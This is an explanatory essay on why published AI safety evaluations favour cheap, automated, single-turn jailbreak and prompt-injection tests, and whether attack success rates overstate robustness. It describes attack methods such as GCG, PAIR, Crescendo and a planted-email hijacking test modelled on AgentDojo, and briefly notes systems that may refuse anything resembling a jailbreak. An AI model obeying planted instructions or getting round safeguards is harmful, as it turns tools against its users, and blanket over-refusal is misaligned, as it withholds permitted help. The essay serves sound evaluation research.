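# Why AI safety evaluations favour threats that are cheap to automate, and whether published robustness claims overstate safety

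## What a threat model is and what makes one cheap to test

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop people from using them to do harm. They train the models to refuse certain requests, and many also filter the models' inputs and outputs. These protective measures are called safeguards. Testers attack a safeguard to find out whether it works, then publish how often the attack succeeded, usually as a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). A low ASR then serves as a robustness claim, a public statement that the system resists attack.

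Those percentages raise the questions of whether testers measure cheap threats more often than expensive ones, and whether the published figures make systems look safer than they are. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a laboratory sends a model 500 prompts from a fixed list, one message each, and reports that 2% of them worked. Its coverage is narrow, but the figure is accurate for what it covers, and it overstates safety only if someone takes it as the model's record against a patient human attacker. If the laboratory instead hires skilled attackers at great expense but scores their work with a program that misses half of the successes, its coverage is good but the reported success rate is too low.

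The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as limited, and lists this as a key challenge for policymakers.

### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and can access, and how much effort they can spend. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for image classifiers and similar systems, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that a security claim cannot be tested without one. If a developer claims only that a model "resists attack", they can dismiss any successful attack by saying they had a different kind of attacker in mind. If the claim covers every possible attacker, it is false, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's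 internals will always win.

To refute a robustness claim, attackers must also stay within its threat model. If a developer claims only that a model withstands single messages from anonymous users, a success after forty messages does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues would still call it useful research, because it shows how much the claim leaves out. For related reasons, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, rules out directly comparing success rates across different threat models.

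Language models face two main kinds of attack, which differ in whether the user is the attacker or the victim. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak is universal when one technique works across many harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. An agent is a model with tools, able to send mail, move money or run code, and the hidden instructions are meant to turn those tools against the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from the direct form, in which the user types the overriding text. The indirect form is also called agent hijacking.

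*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for language models, sets out three levels of access an attacker might have to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. The other two levels are both black-box access. At the higher one, the attacker sees the model's outputs and the score it gave to each possible next piece of text. At the lower one, the attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does.

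Threat models also differ in whether the attack responds to the defence. A static attack set is written before the system under test exists and stays the same whatever the system does, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the particular defence it meets. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptation "of very limited utility", partly for a statistical reason. A tester can estimate a system's average performance by sampling a few hundred cases and taking the mean, but can't estimate its worst case this way. A system that fails on one input in a billion has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million random trials. An adaptive attacker searches for the failure, but even a diligent one may miss it, so the test sets only a lower bound on vulnerability.

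### One test, from prompt to score

*AgentDojo* (2024), built by researchers at ETH Zurich, is a widely used environment for testing prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Here is a harmless test modelled on it.

The tester connects an agent to a simulated mailbox containing a dozen messages. The user's task is to summarise the unread mail, but the tester has planted a sentence in one message asking the agent to send a greeting to an address outside the company. The agent reads the mail, calls whatever tools it chooses and writes its summary. A short program then checks the outbox and scores the attack 1 if it finds a message to the outside address, or 0 if it doesn't. The tester resets the mailbox before running the next scenario. If the attack succeeds in seven of a hundred scenarios, its success rate is 7%.

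The tester also records whether the agent wrote the summary, because an agent that does nothing would score a perfect 0%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a control in AgentDojo in which the user openly asks for the planted task. If the agent cannot send the greeting even then, its failure to obey the hidden sentence shows incompetence rather than resistance.

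Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates generally give the share of attack goals achieved at least once, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. If a tester tries fifty phrasings of one forbidden request and one works, the rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by goals.

### What a test costs

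Testers pay for four things: producing the attack, running the exchange, building the environment in which it takes place, and judging the result.

A fixed prompt set takes some work to write, but later testers only have to download it. Automated search takes computing time. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known white-box method, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to tune one suffix of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words), a total of 256,000 queries. Human red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, have to be paid. Nasr and colleagues regard them as still the best source of attacks fitted to a particular defence, but add that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people vary in skill. They collected their own human attacks through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

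A single-turn attack takes one message and one answer. A multi-turn attack takes several exchanges, and with a human attacker it moves at the speed of a person reading and typing. Attacks on agents also involve tool calls. In *SecPO* (2026), a study of training against prompt injection, each query by the adaptive attacker runs a complete agent episode, which may take several model turns. The study's static attacks cover every task in four AgentDojo suites, while its adaptive attacks cover 80 selected pairs of tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains a similar choice explicitly. It used 420 cases for static attacks and 40 for adaptive ones because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have been "prohibitively expensive". The 40 came from a subset picked for its vulnerability, which makes the static and adaptive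 results harder to compare.

A question-and-answer test needs only access to the model, but testing an agent also requires a simulated mailbox or bank for it to act in, which somebody has to build and maintain. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the center's technical staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it. To test whether an attacker could make an agent download and run a program, they had to give the agent a command line on an isolated Linux system. Once such an environment exists, running a fixed set of attacks costs very little. The AgentDojo researchers estimated that running all 629 security cases on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost about US$35, or less than six cents a case. It is harder to build an environment for a person who probes an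 agent for an afternoon, because they will try things the builders did not foresee, and the simulation has to respond plausibly to those too.

Judging whether an attack worked can cost almost nothing when the attacker's goal leaves a trace, such as the greeting in the outbox. A jailbreak leaves only text, so a person or program must decide whether the text amounts to real help. A program that searches for set phrases costs the least, another model costs more, and an expert costs the most. *AutoRed* (2025), a system that generates attack prompts, used a classifier model to judge 7,000 entries because assessing them by hand would have cost too much. Three experts compared the classifier's verdicts with their own on 200 entries from each of two datasets. A long conversation is even harder to judge because the judge has to read all of it, and the harm may lie in the combination of answers that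 each look innocent.

A fixed list of single messages scored by an automatic judge is therefore cheaper to test on all four counts than a skilled person attacking an agent over many turns.

The attacker's costs can differ from the tester's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rates safeguards by how much an attacker should expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it approximates as the price per attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks tried, times the attempts per candidate. This amount can be small even when testing is expensive. Somebody with free evenings can work on a chatbot for the price of a subscription, while a laboratory that wants to measure the same threat has to recruit such people, pay them and grade their transcripts. Conversely, a developer with access to a model's parameters can run a white-box search that an outside customer cannot. For coverage, the worrying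 threats are those that are cheap to carry out but expensive to measure.

### Automated, single-turn, static, reproducible

These four properties often occur together in cheap tests, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoDojo* that the fixed injection strings in benchmarks such as AgentDojo are hand-written, so those attacks are static and run automatically but were not generated automatically. Crescendo is a multi-turn, adaptive attack that leads a model step by step through harmless-looking messages. It began as a manual technique, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it later became fully automated, with a second model writing the messages.

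AutoDojo is automated, adaptive and designed to be cheap to run. It starts with known injections and keeps them ranked by how many user tasks each one hijacks. In every round, a language model uses the ranking to guess the type of defence and write one new injection, which is then tried on the defended agent. The attacker sees only successes, and the search stops after a small fixed number of rounds.

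Reproducibility is also separate from having a fixed set of prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tester that generates its prompts during the run, and it measures how often a discovered weakness reappears in independent trials. A fixed set does not guarantee identical results, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

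Cost is not the only reason researchers automate safety tests, because they also want results they can compare. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reprints a reviewer's comments on a study of human multi-turn jailbreaks. The reviewer asks how researchers can compare their defences on common ground if red-teamers vary in skill, and calls this one of the reasons for using automated attacks. That is one person's opinion, but the objection is fair, and Ma and colleagues make a similar complaint about attacks that need a human in the loop.

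### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that *k* attempts are independent and equally likely to work. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a little under 10%, 69 attempts give even odds, and 200 give about 87%.

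Chouldechova and colleagues show how this affects published comparisons. One jailbreak study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study sampled 392 responses to each prompt for its own method and scored only the most promising one, but sampled a single response per prompt for GCG. By the formula, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response yields at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Because the two percentages measure different things, the gap between them cannot show which method is better.

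Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chances of success and found that they differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of a set of requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average chance is still 1%, but after 200 attempts on each request the attacker has met only about 49% of the goals, not the 87% the formula predicts. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula with one shared *p* would have predicted practically 100%. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure raises *p*, while a provider that suspends suspicious accounts limits *k*. The dependable way to learn what 25 or 200 attempts achieve is to make them, which takes 25 or 200 times as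 much running and judging. CAISI notes that many evaluation frameworks, including AgentDojo, score a single attempt.

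## Why cheap tests would be expected to dominate and to flatter

A low attack success rate can mean that a system is hard to attack or that the attacks were weak, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone. It follows from logic alone that any error from weak attacks makes the system look safer than it is.

### The lower bound

Let *A* be the set of attacks that a real attacker could use against a system, and let *S* be the set that the testers tried. Write *r*(*a*) for the success rate of attack *a*. If every attack in *S* also belongs to *A*, then

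max *r*(*a*) over *S* ≤ max *r*(*a*) over *A*,

because the best attack in part of a set cannot beat the best in the whole set. The same holds for the share of forbidden goals that at least one attack achieves, since adding an attack can raise that share but never reduce it. A test therefore gives a lower bound on vulnerability, however carefully the testers ran it.

Research on image classifiers has a mirror image of this result. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true value. Stronger attacks tighten the bound but usually need more computation. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Exhaustive search can't show this for a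 language model because there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

Many reports give the average success rate over all the attacks tried, which is lower than the rate for the best attack unless all do equally well. Testers can reduce the average by adding attacks that don't work, but an attacker with a choice will use the one that does. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes a similar point about inputs: a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. Early studies of privacy attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, also used average success rates and underestimated the risk. Later studies concentrated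 on the unusual records that attackers could identify with confidence.

The inequality is guaranteed only if attacks are scored correctly and *S* lies inside *A*. If the judge counts harmless answers as successes, the measured rate in *S* can exceed anything a real attacker would achieve. Tests can also include attacks outside *A*. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) found that two widely used attack tools, nanoGCG and HarmBench, often let through "impossible" attacks, such as those containing control tokens that no user could type into a chat, which make a system look worse than it is. The effect was slight in the paper's trial on a small Llama model, where the white-box method GCG succeeded 78% of the time with nanoGCG's filter and 77% with a strict one. Testers also step outside *A* when they directly attack a model that customers can reach only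 through the company's filters.

The inequality concerns true success rates, but testers only have estimates, so sampling error also matters. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 58%. Robustness claims usually involve low rates, and a system with a true rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of showing no successes in 150 independent trials.

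Even when all the conditions hold, the argument gives only the direction of the error, not its size. The gap is zero if the testers found the best attack, which they may have. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that developers know their protections must go beyond what a test demonstrated but "cannot be certain how far beyond". Their example comes from tests of hacking ability, where the same inference applies. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory bug. A project called Naptime then built better software around the same model and raised the figure to 71% on a single attempt and 100% on several, so the first result had understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

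A failed attack means little without a description of the search behind it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a claim that a model cannot do something as "only as good as the effort spent asking". *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure. It also proves conditions under which a finite search comes close to the full attacker, including that random samples cover the space densely enough. The proofs hold only for a simplified, locally linear picture of a text model, so they don't give chatbot testers a usable number.

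*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more practical check. Researchers modify the defence to make it deliberately vulnerable, then run their original attack on it. If the attack fails on this version, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence of robustness. An attack that passes the check may still miss weaknesses in the real defence.

### A budget of $10,000

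The lower bound concerns the best attack. A separate problem arises when testers pool results from threats that require different amounts of resources to test. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A laboratory divides $10,000 evenly among three threats. Each test costs $1 for the first threat, $100 for the second and $1,000 for the third.

| Threat | Cost per test | Tests bought | Failure rate of the safeguard | Expected failures |
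|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | $1 | 3,333 | 1% | 33.3 |
| Adaptive program | $100 | 33 | 40% | 13.2 |
| Skilled person | $1,000 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| All tests pooled | | 3,369 | 1.4% | 48.6 |

The pooled failure rate is about 1.4%, while the plain average over the three threats is 37%. They differ because, with equal spending on each threat, a threat's weight in the pooled rate is inversely proportional to its cost per test. The fixed prompts therefore make up 99% of the tests, and the pooled rate stays close to their 1% failure rate.

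The 37% is not the true figure either, because it treats the threats as equally common and equally harmful, which they may not be. If 99% of real attacks were fixed prompts, the pooled rate would be a good estimate of how many attacks get through. For one determined attacker who can hire the skilled person, the relevant figure is 70%. Publishing the three rates separately would let readers choose the relevant one, but the third would rest on only three tests. If two of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 99%. The laboratory could instead buy nine tests of each threat for $9,909, but nine tests are too few to measure a failure rate of 1%.

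Pooling also distorts the developer's incentives. If engineers halve the failure rate on fixed prompts, from 1% to 0.5%, the headline failure rate falls from 1.4% to 0.9%. If they instead block every attack by the skilled person, a far greater achievement, the headline rate stays at 1.4%.

### Do expensive attacks succeed more often?

The example assumes that threats that are harder to automate also succeed more often. If all threats succeeded equally often, pooling would do no harm. If the easily automated attacks succeeded most often, pooling would make the system look worse than the plain average does.

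*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect the assumption to hold for language models, which it compares with image classifiers. Researchers studying image classifiers typically allowed the attacker to change each pixel by a small amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and counted a wrong label as success. A program could calculate how each pixel affected the error and use the result to find a strong attack. These automated attacks outperformed people, so for image classifiers the attack that was easy to run also approximated the worst case well.

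Text comes in discrete tokens, so a program can't adjust it gradually, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. Harm also has no formula to maximise, so the program maximises a stand-in, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. The attacks that work best often come from human experts, who use invented characters, long conversations or social engineering. If that is right, the attacks that are easiest to automate are not the strongest.

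They argue that the problem has become harder to define as well as to solve. A limit on pixel changes gave everybody the same *A*. Nothing comparable limits a jailbreak, because any text might work. Researchers also have to decide which successes count, since asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied reveals no new weakness. Evaluation is harder because somebody has to judge free text, and because companies update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

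The paper discusses several objections to this. One is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than making a classifier robust, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can divide a harmful request into innocent questions, which makes "never" hard to specify or test. They largely accept another objection, that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, but they think this reflects progress on the average case and very little progress on the worst case.

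Beyer and colleagues describe faults in the automated tests themselves. Most automated attacks try to force the model to open with a fixed phrase of agreement. A model that would naturally agree in other words resists that phrase and so appears more robust than it is. Mishandling one invisible whitespace token cut GCG's success rate against a Llama 2 model by 28%. Testers also commonly make the model choose its most probable next token every time, while deployed chatbots choose with some randomness and can therefore produce harmful answers that the test misses. All three errors make models look safer than they are, but the impossible attacks make them look less safe. Beyer and colleagues therefore argue that the figures are unreliable and give some reasons to expect them to overstate safety, but they don't claim that every figure does.

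Neither paper recommends abandoning standard tests. Beyer and colleagues want larger shared datasets and fixed attack budgets. Rando and colleagues want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on narrow, well-defined problems, and those who study real-world security to say so.

### Why researchers and companies choose the cheap test

A researcher with a new defence needs results that reviewers can compare with earlier ones, and fixed public datasets provide them. Beyer and colleagues report that the usual sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, generally short single messages in English, and that some studies use as few as 40. Computing costs encourage the use of small sets. Even PAIR, a comparatively efficient method in which one language model rewrites prompts to attack another, can need 60 outputs each from the attacker, the target and the judge for every prompt. Companies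 with large private test collections still publish results on the public sets so that readers can compare them with academic work.

Publication rewards small improvements on these sets. The ICLR Blogposts post *do not write jailbreak papers* compares the field to a new version of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for accuracy. In its author's view, a typical paper varies a known role-playing trick and reports a success rate five points higher. Researchers need a stable test to show a gain that small. Leaderboards need one too, because they rank models by a single score. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes this as the traditional approach to benchmarking. Human testers learn from each model they attack, so their results are harder to compare across models.

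A similar preference appears in tests of how models tend to behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, observe that most of these tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do, instead of putting an agent in the situation and watching. They infer that this is probably for reasons of practical feasibility, and they concede that their evidence on whether the answers predict an agent's conduct is preliminary. The forum post *The Field of AI Alignment* claims more broadly that most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", or choosing problems because they are easy to work on. This is an opinion about the choice of research problems in general, and the post does not discuss testing specifically.

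Strong attacks are also dangerous to publish. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released its first complete jailbreak benchmark in 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) say they withheld the prompts, templates and code because these would help attackers, and used only known attack techniques. This policy is responsible, but it leaves out attacks that nobody has yet prepared for.

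*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build AI safety benchmarks. Four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating takes time and money and brings little reward. One said his team did not know whether anyone was using theirs. The participants in industry based their own safety decisions on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, which companies rarely share, rather than on published benchmarks. One participant saw corporate benchmarks as partly a public-relations exercise. The sample is very small and was recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and the participants whose subject is stated worked on topics such as mental health and bias rather than jailbreaks. Still, if their experience is common, the public record contains the cheap tests but lacks the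 more expensive evidence that companies keep private.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers can train against public attack prompts, which improves the score whether or not the model has become harder to attack by other means. The prompts may also enter the training data by accident when a developer collects text from the web. One benchmark builder interviewed by Li and colleagues considers a prompt valid only until he shares it, and estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes.

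Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot, on public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study, 1,445 in total. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. The model with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

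Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data, but the experiment can't establish this. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may simply have been harder. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, because either way 91% was a poor guide to the model's performance on new attacks.

The model R2D2 is a clearer case because its developers are known to have trained it against GCG. According to Beyer and colleagues, it resists other attacks that, like GCG, try to make the model begin its response with a set phrase, but it remains susceptible to PAIR, which depends much less on one. A test that used only attacks like GCG would have missed this weakness.

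The MLCommons results may contain a stranger example. Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers when testers disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks than when they asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They also list three other possible causes: genuine robustness, failure to understand the disguised prompt, and errors by the automatic judges. They have not yet established which causes are responsible.

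### What cheap tests do well

The MLCommons benchmark is also a good illustration of why people build standard tests. Its testers took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and put them to eight models with downloadable weights. They then applied known jailbreak techniques to the same requests and graded both sets of answers by the same standard. The difference between the two shares of safe answers, which they call the resilience gap, is

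RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack),

where NVR is the non-violating response rate. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Because the requests and the grading stay the same, the comparison separates the effect of the jailbreak from the model's ordinary willingness to answer. A few afternoons of unstructured human red teaming could find worse failures, but could not measure that difference. The 18.65% is an average over eleven attacks and eight systems, so it should not be read as the success rate of someone who picks the best attack for one system.

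Fixed tests are valuable during development for the same reason. An engineer who changes a model's training can rerun yesterday's prompts. If the model now answers requests that it refused yesterday, the change has probably caused a regression, meaning that it broke something that used to work. Repeated runs can rule out chance. The test doesn't have to represent every attacker to catch regressions, and nobody could afford to hire a red team for every intermediate version.

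Small tests can also be enough when the effect is large. Beyer and colleagues, who want bigger datasets, acknowledge that a study with only 50 requests convincingly showed that attacks adapted to particular models reach very high success rates. Small sets also let university groups with little computing power take part and try more ideas. And a field can sometimes progress without good metrics. Image generation advanced quickly while researchers were still criticising its standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception.

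Public tests also give people outside the companies results they can cite. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can establish safety, but they think the results can serve as shared reference points in debates over regulation. They also think evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers, but not a nation state's specialists. A cheap test may therefore come fairly close to measuring the real risk if the threat model is limited to amateurs.

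A safe model has to pass cheap tests, because anyone can copy and paste an attack from a public list, and a model that falls to one is vulnerable to almost anyone. This is true even if the listed attacks are not a representative sample. But passing is not enough to show that a model is safe, and it counts even as a minimum only if the model is still useful.

The case from comparability is limited because safety benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them alike. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.10, with no statistical evidence of agreement. Some disagreement is legitimate because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk,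 and a model can resist hidden instructions yet still carry out a harmful request from its user. But a buyer who picks the safest model on one benchmark has no assurance that it would rank well on another.

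## Surveys of what safety benchmarks measure

Several surveys have found that published safety benchmarks lean towards threats that are cheap to test, as expected if the cost of testing decides which threats get measured. Each survey's result depends a good deal on what the researchers chose to count. The surveys cover both the subject of a test, such as bias or hacking, and its format, such as a single message or a long exchange. Cost explains the format more convincingly than the subject.

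### A review of 210 benchmarks

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* classifies 210 safety benchmarks from preprints and conference papers in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It uses the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool that divides risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

In 170 of the benchmarks (81%), the builders chose both the risk and its triggers in advance, for example by using a list of known jailbreak prompts. Another 33 also use methods to find new instances of a familiar risk, such as a program that repeatedly alters prompts to find ones that work. Five cover problems that are well documented in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as a model's weaker performance on data unlike its training data. Two are designed to find behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

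These numbers depend on the coders' judgement. Two of the researchers labelled ten benchmarks separately and discussed their differences, and the team then revised its rules. All five researchers then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each label. They do not report how often coders working independently agreed, and they describe their exact counts as "indicative trends". If a team uses a program to discover new jailbreaks and then publishes the best ones as a fixed list, a coder could file the result under predefined risks or under the search for new ones. Such cases must exist, because at least nine of the 33 benchmarks that search for new instances run on fixed data (only 24 of all 210 benchmarks do not).

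The team stopped collecting benchmarks once further batches added no new patterns. That is a sensible way to find themes, but it doesn't make the percentages representative of all benchmarks. The team also defined safety broadly enough to include fairness and privacy, so a test for stereotyped answers counts as much as a test of jailbreaks. The percentages for attack benchmarks alone could be quite different.

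The matrix is also a poor guide to cost. The count for unanticipated risks is almost guaranteed to be near zero, because it is hard to build a benchmark for a risk nobody has thought of. A program that alters prompts automatically can be cheap to run, but it belongs with the 33 rather than the 170.

The review's figures on format are better evidence. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 (89%) use fixed data, 143 (68%) consist of isolated single-turn exchanges, and 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail. The researchers don't report how many combine all three features, but the totals imply that between 75 (36%) and 143 (68%) do. Those benchmarks have most of the features of a test that is cheap to automate, although pass-or-fail scoring can also be done by an expert.

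A pass rate discards information that matters for safety. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. A pass rate also does not account for how often people make each kind of request. In one of the review's examples, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. The researchers multiplied the share of requests it did not refuse by how common each subject is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated that about 1.15% of all queries would lead to sexual content and 0.12% to violent or extremist content, a tenfold difference despite similar refusal rates. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the model refuses ordinary requests as often as test prompts.

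Only 72 benchmarks (34%) state what they leave out, and readers of the other 138 have to work out the limits for themselves.

### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finalised in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; and loss of control over AI systems. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how far widely used benchmarks cover these risks.

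They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with any of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies listed in the Code. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which systemic risk, so the team matched them by hand. The last column below shows the capability closest to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Labels counted | Published coverage | Labels for the closest capability |
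|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulate, persuade or deceive) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evade human oversight) |

The 88.2% is the number of relevant labels divided by the number of questions, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. Almost all of these labels are for a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state falsehoods as fact (104,640 labels), or for discriminatory bias (56,249). Most of the hallucination labels are on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. A history exam question can therefore count as a test of manipulation. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, supplies another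 30%.

If we count only the closest capability, manipulation's lead over cyber offence falls from 108:1 to about 21:1, while its lead over CBRN falls only from 51:1 to 38:1. The imbalance is smaller, but coverage is worse for every risk, including manipulation.

The small totals are also inflated. More than half of the CBRN labels are for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and nearly all of those come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's questions and the hallucination label to the same number, which suggests that it routinely applied the two together. Of the 844 loss-of-control labels, 813 are for misalignment with human values, and most of those are on exam questions about ethical theories.

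Prandi and colleagues checked Gemini against human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. However, a sample of that size would probably include none of the 17 CBRN questions, so the check supports the large categories but barely tests the very small ones.

Counting questions also doesn't account for the work each one took. A multiple-choice item counts as one, and so would a simulated break-in that took a week to build. In the invented $10,000 budget described earlier, the laboratory divided its money evenly between 3,333 fixed prompts and three sessions with a skilled person, but a count of those tests would show a huge imbalance.

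The choice of benchmarks also shaped the result. All six are question-and-answer sets, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. The team's own list of tests that developers cite includes some from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that appear in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, but none of these are among the six. The study also deliberately excludes private tests. Prandi and colleagues know that companies commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that evidence outside the public record can't close a gap in public accountability. That is reasonable for a study of compliance, but a zero in their table shows only that six public benchmarks lack a given test, and someone may still have run one elsewhere.

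A newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), found public benchmarks for all four risks. It lists eleven entries for manipulation, five for cyber offence, three for CBRN and one for loss of control. The researchers chose the tests they thought gave the clearest evidence, so this is not a census either. Still, the list has about twice as many entries for manipulation as for cyber offence. Loss of control remains the category with the fewest entries, and its only one consists of forced-choice questions about matters such as whether the model wants power or survival.

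Emmerson and colleagues also tested whether the easily automated format makes models look safer. They ran 18 models on the original items, on altered versions, and on versions set inside a simulated deployment with documents and a conversation history. Altering the items barely changed the average score, and every model stayed within four points of its original score out of 100. In the simulated deployments, seven models looked safer and eleven looked less safe. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 80 to 88, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52. Adding deployment context therefore doesn't always lower the score, at least when no attacker is adapting to the model.

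Using each item's lowest score instead of its average cut the results by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. The altered items were also imperfect substitutes, since a human checker judged that 83% of a sample still tested the original harm.

### How the datasets accumulated

The emphasis on bias goes back to the first safety datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 25 from before 2022, 14 measured social bias. Many early datasets asked a model to finish a sentence or fill in a missing word, because language models could do those tasks at the time. Datasets designed to get past a model's safety training came later, and the review counts 13 from August 2023 onwards.

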